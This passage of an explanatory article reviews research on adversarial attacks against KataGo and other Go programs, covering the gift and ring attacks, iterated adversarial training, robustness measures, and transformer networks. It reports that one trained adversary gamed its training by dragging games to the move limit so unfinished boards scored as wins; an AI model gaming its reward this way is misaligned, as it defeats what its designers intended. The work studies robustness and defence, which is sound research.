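|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift, White to move | empty | white | empty |
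| White adds a stone | white | white | empty |
| Black captures both stones | empty | empty | black |
| White recaptures | empty | white | empty |

The last row is identical to the first, so positional superko forbids the recapture. Situational superko would allow it, because it was White's turn before the gift and it would be Black's turn after the recapture.

White now has to play elsewhere, and Black plays on the middle point, which makes the left point an eye. If the black group already has another eye, it is alive. White only needed to leave the position alone, because the stone on the middle point was enough to prevent the eye.

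White can get out of this only by making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, as in an ordinary ko. Pelrine therefore played very solidly when he used this attack, to leave KataGo few threats.

In a sample game on FAR AI's page, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, so another gift there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that gift at move 344. The adversary captured the stones and two moves later had its second eye. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

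The gift is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks every point where superko forbids a move. Even if the recapture were legal, KataGo would gain nothing, since the board would return to its earlier state. But the exact form of the superko rule almost never affects the right move, so training put little pressure on the network to learn when it does. A pointless exchange also appears harmless when KataGo evaluates the game as already won.

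Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with the gift attack only when the network played without search. At 256 and 512 visits he set up the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the gift. He thinks the adversary also balances the values of moves elsewhere on the board in a way that a person would find hard to judge.

The adversary was much less successful against KataGo networks released at other times. Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the flaw was probably there all along and this adversary had specialised in reaching those positions against one network. After he added positions from its games to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

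Training the gift adversary also exposed a flaw in the attack method. After 475 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the researchers found that the adversary was using ko fights to drag games out to the 900-move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, which could give the adversary a win it could not have completed. 59% of its games ended this way. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%. The adversary stopped only when the researchers made the penalty worse than the heaviest possible ordinary defeat.

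### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding depends on people who know Go well enough to pick useful positions. Tseng and colleagues wanted a defence that needed no such knowledge and covered more than one kind of attack, so they alternated between training a defender and an attacker. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round they trained the network against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then froze it and fine-tuned the adversary to beat it. After nine rounds they had the final network, v9, and adversary, a9.

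In the defence phase, 18% of the network's games were against the frozen adversary and the rest were self-play. A self-play game yields about twice as much data because the network learns from both sides' moves, so self-play supplied about 90% of the data. In earlier trials, a self-play share of 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, while 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

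The defence phases took 282 GPU-days in total and the attack phases 5,114. The shortest defence phase took 8 GPU-days, and the attack phase that followed it took 1,195. Much of the difference arose because the network only had to learn to punish one opponent with a weak, predictable strategy, while the adversary had to discover a trap that still worked.

Each new version of the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained with. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached 100%, and it still lost often with very few visits. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 did not remove the remaining losses.

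Every adversary attacked a ring, but the stones inside the ring changed from round to round. The first-round adversary built a small living group there, and the second a very large one. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversary claimed territory and let KataGo invade it. The invasion cut off a few stones and put a ring around them. Later adversaries added kos. The last one, a9, settled on a diamond of four stones, which KataGo surrounds with a square. A human player would defend against all of these in the same way.

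The researchers trained no defence against a9, because they wanted to know whether v9 could withstand a further attack, and it could not. Although a9 had trained against opponents with at most 512 visits per move, it won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. a9 also beat every earlier version of the network, including three whose adversaries had done poorly. Those three had probably looked robust only because their adversaries had got stuck during training.

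The adversarially trained network, v9, was also weaker in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against v9, a gap of about 115 Elo points. That is a little less than the gain from doubling KataGo's visits. The games against adversaries may not account for the whole gap, since the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's self-play and trained v9 under a single rule set.

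### Two adversaries that v9 had never met

Because an attacker would not normally have the intermediate networks that a9 had trained against, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries directly against v9. One started from the same early, non-cyclic version as the gift adversary but still learned to attack rings. They call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari.

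This adversary leads KataGo to build bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The shape is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner plays on the other. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which v9 had a large ring containing several such joints by move 102. The adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring and then threatened the joints one after another. Each time v9 connected, it filled one of the ring's own liberties. Its last connection, at move 222, left the ring with a single liberty, and the adversary captured the ring on the next move. v9 could have saved it by capturing one of the many black stones in atari.

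The other adversary was fine-tuned from the original cyclic adversary in only 211 GPU-days. The researchers call it the stalling adversary because it passes for its first few moves. In one sample game it placed its first stone at move 9. It is unclear how passing helps. Passing may produce positions unlike those in KataGo's training, or it may suit the long groups this adversary tends to build near the edge, which leave KataGo room to form a ring in the centre.

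When KataGo plays White, it could win immediately by answering an opening pass with a pass, because komi would decide the game on an empty board. A default setting prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the stalling adversary when the adversary plays Black, but the researchers expect that training without the default setting would have produced some other cyclic attack.

At 512 visits, the atari adversary won 81% of its games against v9 and the stalling adversary won 91%. At 4,096 visits they won 4% and 5%. a9 shows that v9 has weaknesses at high visits too, so the drop means only that these two adversaries did not find them. The drop looks like partial success for the defence because the original adversary's attack on the 2022 network had still worked against far more search than was used in its training.

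It is hard to predict how much more training they would have needed. The original adversary stalled for a long time before it suddenly learned to beat opponents that search. The atari adversary's results had levelled off when the researchers stopped training it, and with more training they might have stayed flat or jumped in the same way. The starting point also matters, but a strong one does not guarantee success. An adversary that started from the 2022 network itself did not improve against that network in 50 million training steps.

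### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues express each adversary's training cost as a share of its victim's. Every adversary in the table used 600 visits per move.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary | Share of victim's training compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 4,096 | original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 network | 4,096 | fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | 47% |
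| May 2023 network | 100,000 | fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network | 512 | gift | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | continuous | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | continuous | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 network | 4,096 | big | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | big | 9% | 56% |
| v9 | 512 | atari | 5% | 81% |
| v9 | 4,096 | atari | 5% | 4% |
| v9 | 512 | stalling | 9% | 91% |
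| v9 | 4,096 | stalling | 9% | 5% |
| v9 | 4,096 | a9 | 26% | 59% |
| v9 | 65,536 | a9 | 26% | 42% |

Each adversary's share includes the computation used to train the earlier adversary it started from. The figure for v9 also includes the computation used to train the adversaries its defence required. If we count only v9's own training, a9's share rises from 26% to 33% and the atari adversary's from 5% to 6%.

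The researchers use these costs to define training-compute robustness. For a player $\pi$ with a fixed amount of computation per move, the level-$p$ robustness is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} \{\, C(\pi') \;:\; \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\}$$

where $C(\pi')$ is the computation needed to train the opponent $\pi'$, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$. At $p = 0.5$, this is the cost of the cheapest opponent that wins half its games. Nobody can search through all the ways of training an opponent, so every experiment gives only an upper limit. Repeating the victim's own training would produce an equal player, so the cost at $p = 0.5$ is never more than the victim's own.

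The original adversary was winning most of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits within 750 GPU-days, so attacking that network takes at most that much compute, or 3.5% of the compute used to train it. For the May 2024 network at the same number of visits, the big adversary gives an upper limit of 3,671 GPU-days, or 9%. For v9, a9 gives an upper limit of 7,337 GPU-days, or 26%. If these limits are about equally close to the compute actually needed, the defended networks seem to take five to ten times as much compute to attack as the 2022 network.

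An attacker who already has an adversary needs much less computation. Fine-tuning the big adversary took 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. A defender who publishes a new network therefore has to expect attackers to fine-tune their earlier adversaries against it, as these researchers did.

### Could a human have done better?

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the amount of computation. They call a system human-robust if it never fails where a person of ordinary skill would succeed. To make this precise, they imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and may ask a human to take over some of the system's decisions. The system is not human-robust if the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result without hindsight.

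The observer chooses the moments because a human deciding when to intervene would have to predict the system's mistakes. Requiring consistency excludes lucky guesses. Requiring intention excludes players who do the right thing for the wrong reason, such as Go beginners who capture stones that could not escape anyway. These captures waste moves but can deprive an adversary of stones it needs later. A beginner who learns that the captures are unnecessary will stop making them and lose the protection.

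The definition also specifies a set of opponents, because no machine could satisfy it against every possible opponent. For example, an all-powerful opponent might beat the machine every time but resign whenever it detected that it was playing a human.

Tseng and colleagues found that none of the defended networks was human-robust against adversaries that an attacker can train with reasonable resources. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring. Against the gift attack, she would not give away the two stones. Against the atari adversary, she would only need to avoid filling the ring's last spare liberty.

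The test somewhat favors the human, because being asked to take over at a particular move hints that the move matters. A tired amateur at move 222 of a real game gets no such hint. The researchers acknowledge that their observer gives the human some advantage, though less than full hindsight would. But these positions are easy enough that the hint probably makes little difference.

The standard is also very strict, because a failure counts no matter how rare it is. A network that misjudged one ring in a million would still fail if an adversary could reliably produce that ring.

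### Did the defences fail?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, because each defence stopped the attack it had trained on but none stopped a new one. Their summary, *Beyond the Board*, adds that the new attacks took more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The results at high visit counts support this. One adversary won 72% of its games against the 2022 network at ten million visits. No later adversary has done as well against a defended network, even at 65,536 visits.

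After May 2023, attacks on KataGo's own defended networks succeeded more often, even as the networks trained on more seeded games. At 4,096 visits, the best adversary against each successive network won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of games. Each adversary also had more training than the last, so these results do not prove that the networks became more vulnerable, but they show that the extra seeded games were not enough to keep up with the attacks.

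KataGo may have trained on too few seeded games. Its training between December 2022 and May 2024 took about 18,400 GPU-days. If seeded games took as much compute as ordinary ones and made up 0.3% of the total, they used about 55 GPU-days. Researchers used more than 4,200 GPU-days to fine-tune four adversaries against these networks. KataGo's developers could have run far more seeded games, although a much larger share might have weakened KataGo at ordinary Go.

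Iterated training used a larger share of adversarial games, but only for a short time. Its defence training took 282 GPU-days, 1.3% of the compute used to train the 2022 network, and all nine adversaries descended from the same one. No experiment has combined a large share of adversarial games with long training and many unrelated attackers. Tseng and colleagues think this might work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute.

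Wu is more doubtful that adding examples can solve the problem completely. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the problem unsolved. Races to capture vary in the groups' liberties, which of these they share, the size of their eyes, any kos, and the number of groups. A ring adds further variations. Even eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 combinations, and an adversary needs only one that the network gets wrong.

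Whether adversarial training can work depends on how much the network learns about one combination from another. The iterated networks learned enough to keep beating old adversaries, and KataGo recovered from the continuous adversary faster than from the original one. But 293 GPU-days were enough to find a ring that the May 2024 network still misjudged. Human players usually understand the whole class after a few examples, while KataGo has needed new ones for each variation researchers found.

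### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network seems to be the newest KataGo network against which anyone has published a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues chose it in the summer of 2024, when it was the strongest 18-block network. KataGo's developers had already released a larger 28-block network on 2 May, but to attack it the researchers would have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their modified code.

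KataGo's networks have changed since then. The update log of its public training run records a much larger 40-block network in April 2026, trained by a contributor and the company ZhiziGo, and a switch to transformer networks for self-play in late August. By November 2026 the run had produced more than 106 million training games. The log lists no test of any of these networks against the cyclic or gift adversaries.

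The newer networks are stronger at ordinary Go, but strength alone has not reliably protected them. The May 2024 network was stronger than the 2022 network and had trained on many more rings, and it still lost most of its games to the big adversary at 65,536 visits. More seeded games and larger networks may have helped since then. Measuring how much would require training a new adversary, because an old one can lose badly to a network that is still easy to exploit.

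Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream in August 2026 that a human can beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be stupid and playing chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine handicap stones, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. He did not specify a network or number of visits, and his description fits the 2023 wins as well as any recent game, so his remarks do not show whether the method works against KataGo's current networks.

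## Transformers instead of convolutions, and the case against self-play

Adversarial training changed the games KataGo learned from but not the design of its network. That network was convolutional, as were those of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Sai, and probably those of the closed programs Golaxy and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspected that this shared design might explain why all of these programs are vulnerable to the ring attack. Wu had traced the error to a way of counting that suits layers which pass information only between neighbouring points. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a transformer network and attacked it too.

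### A Go program built on attention

They chose a vision transformer, a version for images of the design behind language models. It cuts the board into small patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch then collects information from all the others:

$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt d}}$$

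Here $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are lists of numbers that the layer computes from the patches, and $d$ is the length of $q_i$. In this operation, called attention, the weight $a_{ij}$ is large when $q_i$ matches $k_j$, so patch $i$ takes most of its information from the patches that match it best.

Unlike a convolution's fixed filters, attention weights depend on the position, and they can link any two patches in a single layer. Information could therefore pass directly between stones on opposite sides of a ring. KataGo's convolutional network also had some information about the whole board, because Wu had added layers that average features over all of it. In a podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, he said this lets the network take account of, for example, a ko in the opposite corner. But such an average does not show which distant stones a given stone is connected to.

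The new network has 16 layers and 29 million weights, compared with 47 million in the 2022 network. It splits a full board, padded to 20 by 20 points, into 100 two-by-two patches. The researchers kept KataGo's inputs, output heads and tree search and changed only the part in between, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

They also trained the network only on games that transformers had played. Other researchers had already trained Go transformers on games by human players or convolutional programs, but a network that learns from KataGo's games might copy KataGo's mistakes. Training started with a 4-layer network. When its progress slowed, an 8-layer network learned from its games and then continued training by self-play. The 16-layer network then started from the 8-layer network's games in the same way.

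Tseng and colleagues used 1,247 GPU-days for training, but estimate that it would have taken 563 if they had not mistakenly run the network in a slower number format than necessary. The lower figure is less than 3% of the compute they estimate for the 2022 network.

Based on games against KataGo networks, the transformer was rated 3863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached on goratings.org was 3877. Both transformer ratings depend on an uncertain estimate that the 2022 network is rated 2738 without search. The transformer also played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, mostly giving its human opponents a handicap, and reached ninth place there.

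The researchers then paid two professionals to play the program at 65,536 visits, and FAR AI's *Vision transformer* includes the game records. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, who opened with Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger and gained a large early advantage. Li agreed to avoid that sequence in the rematch, and the program won by 4 points. Li's games are weaker evidence than Yang's because Li had only five minutes per game before overtime, while Yang had 90. Three games are too few to establish the program's strength, but the results are consistent with a rating near the top of human play.

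### The ring attack still works

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without any further training. Its win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had been similar, and it had never played a transformer in training.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer, which played with at most 2,048 visits. The new version won 78% of its games against the transformer with 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning would have taken 409 GPU-days with the faster number format, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the original adversary's training, the total is more than four times the compute used to train the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists, but not that it takes little compute to exploit in a program trained this briefly.

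The fine-tuned adversary usually sets up the ring in the centre and crowds the rest of the board with stones. In one game on FAR AI's page, it claimed the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed a ring around the adversary's stones at move 248. Seven moves later, the transformer captured the stones inside the ring, which is how a human would normally escape. But the adversary formed a new group in the empty space. The ring was lost by move 283, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

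Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He gave the groups surrounding the ring many liberties, so that the program could save itself only by detecting the danger early. He found this the easiest of the attacks he had copied from the later adversaries.

To see when the weakness appeared, the researchers played both adversaries against saved versions of the transformer from throughout its training. It was vulnerable early on and became more vulnerable as it got stronger. Each switch to a larger network, which began with random weights, briefly lowered the adversaries' win rates. The win rates rose again while the larger network was learning from its predecessor's games, before it had played any of its own, so those games were evidently enough to teach it the error.

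As a control, the researchers trained a 10-block convolutional network in the same way for 121 GPU-days. It was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, and it too became more vulnerable as it improved. It also lost heavily to the adversary fine-tuned against the transformer, so that attack did not depend on anything specific to attention. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that transformers may be marginally more robust.

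The adversary is a weak player that wins by exploiting habits of good play, so a stronger program can lose to it more often than a weaker one. This is also why a very early KataGo checkpoint escaped some of its traps.

### Is the transformer too shallow?

Judging a ring requires combining information from a large part of the board, and sixteen layers should in principle be enough to do this. Suppose each stone starts with a list of the stones it touches, and in each layer adds the lists of all the stones already on its list. The list then reaches twice as far along the group with each layer, so after four layers every stone in a ring of 32 has a complete list of the ring. A network that passes information one point per layer would need 16 layers. However, this only shows that the network could carry out such a procedure, not that training would find it.

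Tseng and colleagues tested the objection on smaller boards, where the network has less information to combine. If depth were the problem, the transformer should do much better there than a convolutional network. Wang and colleagues had found that the original adversary could capture the 2022 network's rings on boards of 12 by 12 and larger. The fine-tuned adversary beat the transformer on boards as small as 13 by 13, nearly the same minimum size.

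The researchers also built a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring cut this to 1.7%, so the error depended on the ring. On this small board, a moderate search of 2,048 visits was enough to correct it, lowering White's chance in the original position to 6.5%.

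These results make it unlikely that a few more layers would help, but Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would judge rings correctly. A network trained for longer might also do better. Another 16-layer transformer, which they trained on KataGo's games, was about 277 Elo points stronger than their own, so the design had room to improve. But in their experiment, more training had increased vulnerability.

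### Mixing convolutions and attention

A second group found a larger benefit from attention. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced ResTNet, a network that uses convolutional blocks to pick up local patterns and places attention blocks between them to connect distant parts of the board. Unlike the vision transformer, ResTNet treats every point of the board as a separate patch.

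The researchers compared different orders of six convolutional or attention blocks on a 9-by-9 board, giving each program two seconds per move against four KataGo networks. Six convolutional blocks won 54.6% of the games and six attention blocks won 39.9%. The best order, two convolutional blocks followed by one attention block, repeated once, won 60.8%. Starting with an attention block lowered this to 43.9%, which suggests that the network needs to process local patterns first.

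The full-board experiment compared a 10-block network containing three attention blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both networks trained on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

| Measure on the 19-by-19 board | Convolutions only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against four early KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Mean squared error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
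| Games in which the cyclic adversary's attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

For the third row, Ju and colleagues took openings from 24 published games by the original adversary, all with a ring already on the board. Each network played 30 games from each opening. ResTNet did better from all 24, but the improvement varied widely. The adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 0% in one opening but only from 20% to 17% in another.

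The error in the second row is still large. The network predicts ownership on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. A network that predicted 0 ("undecided") for every stone in a ring would have a mean squared error of 1. ResTNet's average is slightly worse than that, and its error was above 1 in 11 of the 24 games, compared with 20 for the convolutional network. So ResTNet was less often confidently wrong, but it had not learned to judge rings reliably.

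No one trained a new adversary against ResTNet either. KataGo's May 2023 network also resisted the original adversary until fine-tuning made the attack work again, so a success rate of 23.9% before any fine-tuning is weak evidence that ResTNet is robust. Ju and colleagues also do not state how much search the networks used in these games, so nobody can compare the figures directly with Tseng and colleagues' results.

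The comparison is still informative because the two networks had the same number of blocks and learned from the same games. Attention cut successful attacks by about two thirds, so a network's design influences how badly it misjudges rings, even though replacing convolutions altogether did not remove the problem. Ju and colleagues expect self-play to make ResTNet more robust still, but the vision transformer became more vulnerable during self-play, which gives reason to doubt this.

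### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues found their transformer slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same computation per move. This was a practical reason to stay with convolutions in 2024, but no longer is. Monroe's *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a transformer designed around the board's squares added more than 100 Elo points to the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, which went on to win tournaments against Stockfish.

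KataGo followed in July 2026 with its first official release to support transformers. The project describes them in its update log as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. After the run switched to them for self-play in August, a transformer became its strongest reliably rated network. In September, the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

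Whether these transformers handle rings better is unknown. Even if they do, the reason would be unclear, because KataGo has added ring positions to its training games since December 2022, whereas the 2024 transformer was trained without them. The improvement could come from attention, the added positions, or greater strength. To separate these causes, someone would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games and then train a new adversary against each.

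### Why self-play might preserve the error

Since convolutions are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues point to the training method as a likely remaining explanation. In self-play, a program faces only an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. If the program evaluates a ring as safe, so does its opponent, and neither is likely to attack it.

The value head learns how often a position leads to a win in these games. Suppose a ring is doomed, and its owner will win unless the opponent captures it. If the opponent goes through with the capture in a share $a$ of the games, the winning chance that the value head learns for the ring's owner is

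$$\hat p = 1 - a$$

If the opponent captures one doomed ring in a hundred, the value head learns to give the ring's owner a 99% chance of winning, which is accurate for games between two copies of the program but completely wrong about the position. The next round of training preserves this error, because a search that relies on the 99% finds little to gain from filling the ring's liberties, and $a$ stays small. The number is only an illustration, but it shows how a network can be confidently wrong about a position without making a large error on its own training games.

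An adversary escapes this loop because it learns from games against the victim, in which attacking rings pays.

The Flying Dagger opening gives some independent support to the case against self-play. KataGo's developers had added positions to its training to fix a weakness in this opening. Tseng and colleagues' transformer trained without those positions and misplayed the opening against Li. Self-play had evidently left both programs with this weakness, which is unrelated to rings.

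But the self-play explanation doesn't easily account for Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, which learned from human games yet was confidently wrong about most rings and lost 70% of its games from the ring openings. Strong human players seldom build large rings but know how to capture them, so the few rings in their games mostly have the right outcome. Rings are also rare in self-play games, where the outcome is often wrong. Since this network failed even after learning from human games, rarity alone may be enough to cause the error. The evidence is limited, because the network was small and trained only briefly, but it suggests that replacing self-play would not fix the problem unless the replacement also produced many more games with rings.

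The adversarially trained networks support the same conclusion, since they learned to handle the rings in their training games without learning a rule that covered the rest. After the transformer experiment, Tseng and colleagues therefore still see two possible explanations, the AlphaZero style of training or deep learning more generally. If networks need many examples of each variation, the opponent they train against has to attack rings in a great many ways.

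### Training against other opponents

The direct test would be to train a Go program by a method that does not rely on playing a single copy of itself, then train a new adversary against it and compare the compute needed with that for attacking a program trained by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest several such training methods from research on games with more than one player.

In population training, a program plays against many opponents. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league that included exploiters, programs rewarded for finding weaknesses in the main players. Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler version in 2022 on two small simulated games. Training against a larger population made an agent more robust, in that a new adversary needed more training to beat it.

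A large population is not enough by itself. Ten copies of KataGo from different stages of training would probably all misjudge rings, so the program would learn little about rings from playing them. Something like an exploiter is necessary, and exploiters take a lot of computation to train in Go. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, so ten that each took as much would need slightly more computation than the entire training of the 2022 network.

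Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, are a more systematic way of choosing the opponents. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play every program in the collection against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Work out the best mixture of these programs, treating the choice of program as a game in its own right.
3. Train a new program to beat that mixture.
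4. Add it to the collection.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why this avoids the cycles of naive self-play. If the collection contains only rock, the new program learns paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is paper alone, so the next program learns scissors. With all three in the collection, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new program can beat it.

Victim-play is already a form of the third step, with a single frozen program in place of the mixture. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence also resemble PSRO, except that each side trained mainly against the other's latest version. Their networks failed by losing to new variations of the ring rather than by cycling between strategies, so PSRO's protection against cycles would not address the problem. PSRO would have to help by finding variations faster, and the compute required could be enormous. The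 nine attack phases averaged 568 GPU-days each. If a network generalized so badly that each of the 6,561 combinations in the earlier example needed its own phase, the attacks would take about 170 times as much compute as training the 2022 network.

DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues presented in 2022, learned the board game Stratego by a different route. Tseng and colleagues note that Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go. DeepNash trains by self-play, but it changes the reward. Whenever a player makes a move $m$ in a position $s$, that player pays the opponent

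$$\eta\,\log\frac{\pi(m\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the player's current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, and $\eta$ sets the size of the payment. A move that the player now makes more often than the reference policy would costs something, and one that it makes less often earns something. This damps the swings of ordinary self-play, so that learning settles on a stable solution of the altered game. That solution becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats. In theory, the solutions approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game, where exploitability is zero.

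For rings, the bonus might help by discouraging a policy from abandoning any move completely. If the reference policy fills a ring's liberties 5% of the time, a player that does so less often gets a bonus each time it does, and the bonus grows as the move becomes rarer. Players might then capture more doomed rings in training, which would raise $a$ in the formula above. But the guarantee assumes that the program learns the right response in every position. A neural network that trains on sampled games learns little about positions that hardly ever arise, and DeepNash's reward does not encourage its players to build rings. Stratego players also hide their pieces and have to be unpredictable, while perfect play in Go needs no randomness.

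DeepMind used a mild form of population training for the original AlphaGo, in which one of its networks played randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to keep it from adapting too closely to a single opponent. Those versions all came from the same line of training and none was an exploiter, so they could share a blind spot. Tseng and colleagues propose PSRO and the DeepNash method as future work but tested neither.

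A first experiment does not need a full-size board. Tseng and colleagues recommend at least 13 by 13, which has fewer than half the points of a full board but still leaves room for the ring attack. They advise against very small boards because KataGo already plays almost perfectly on 8 by 8, so robustness there would be weak evidence of robustness on harder problems.
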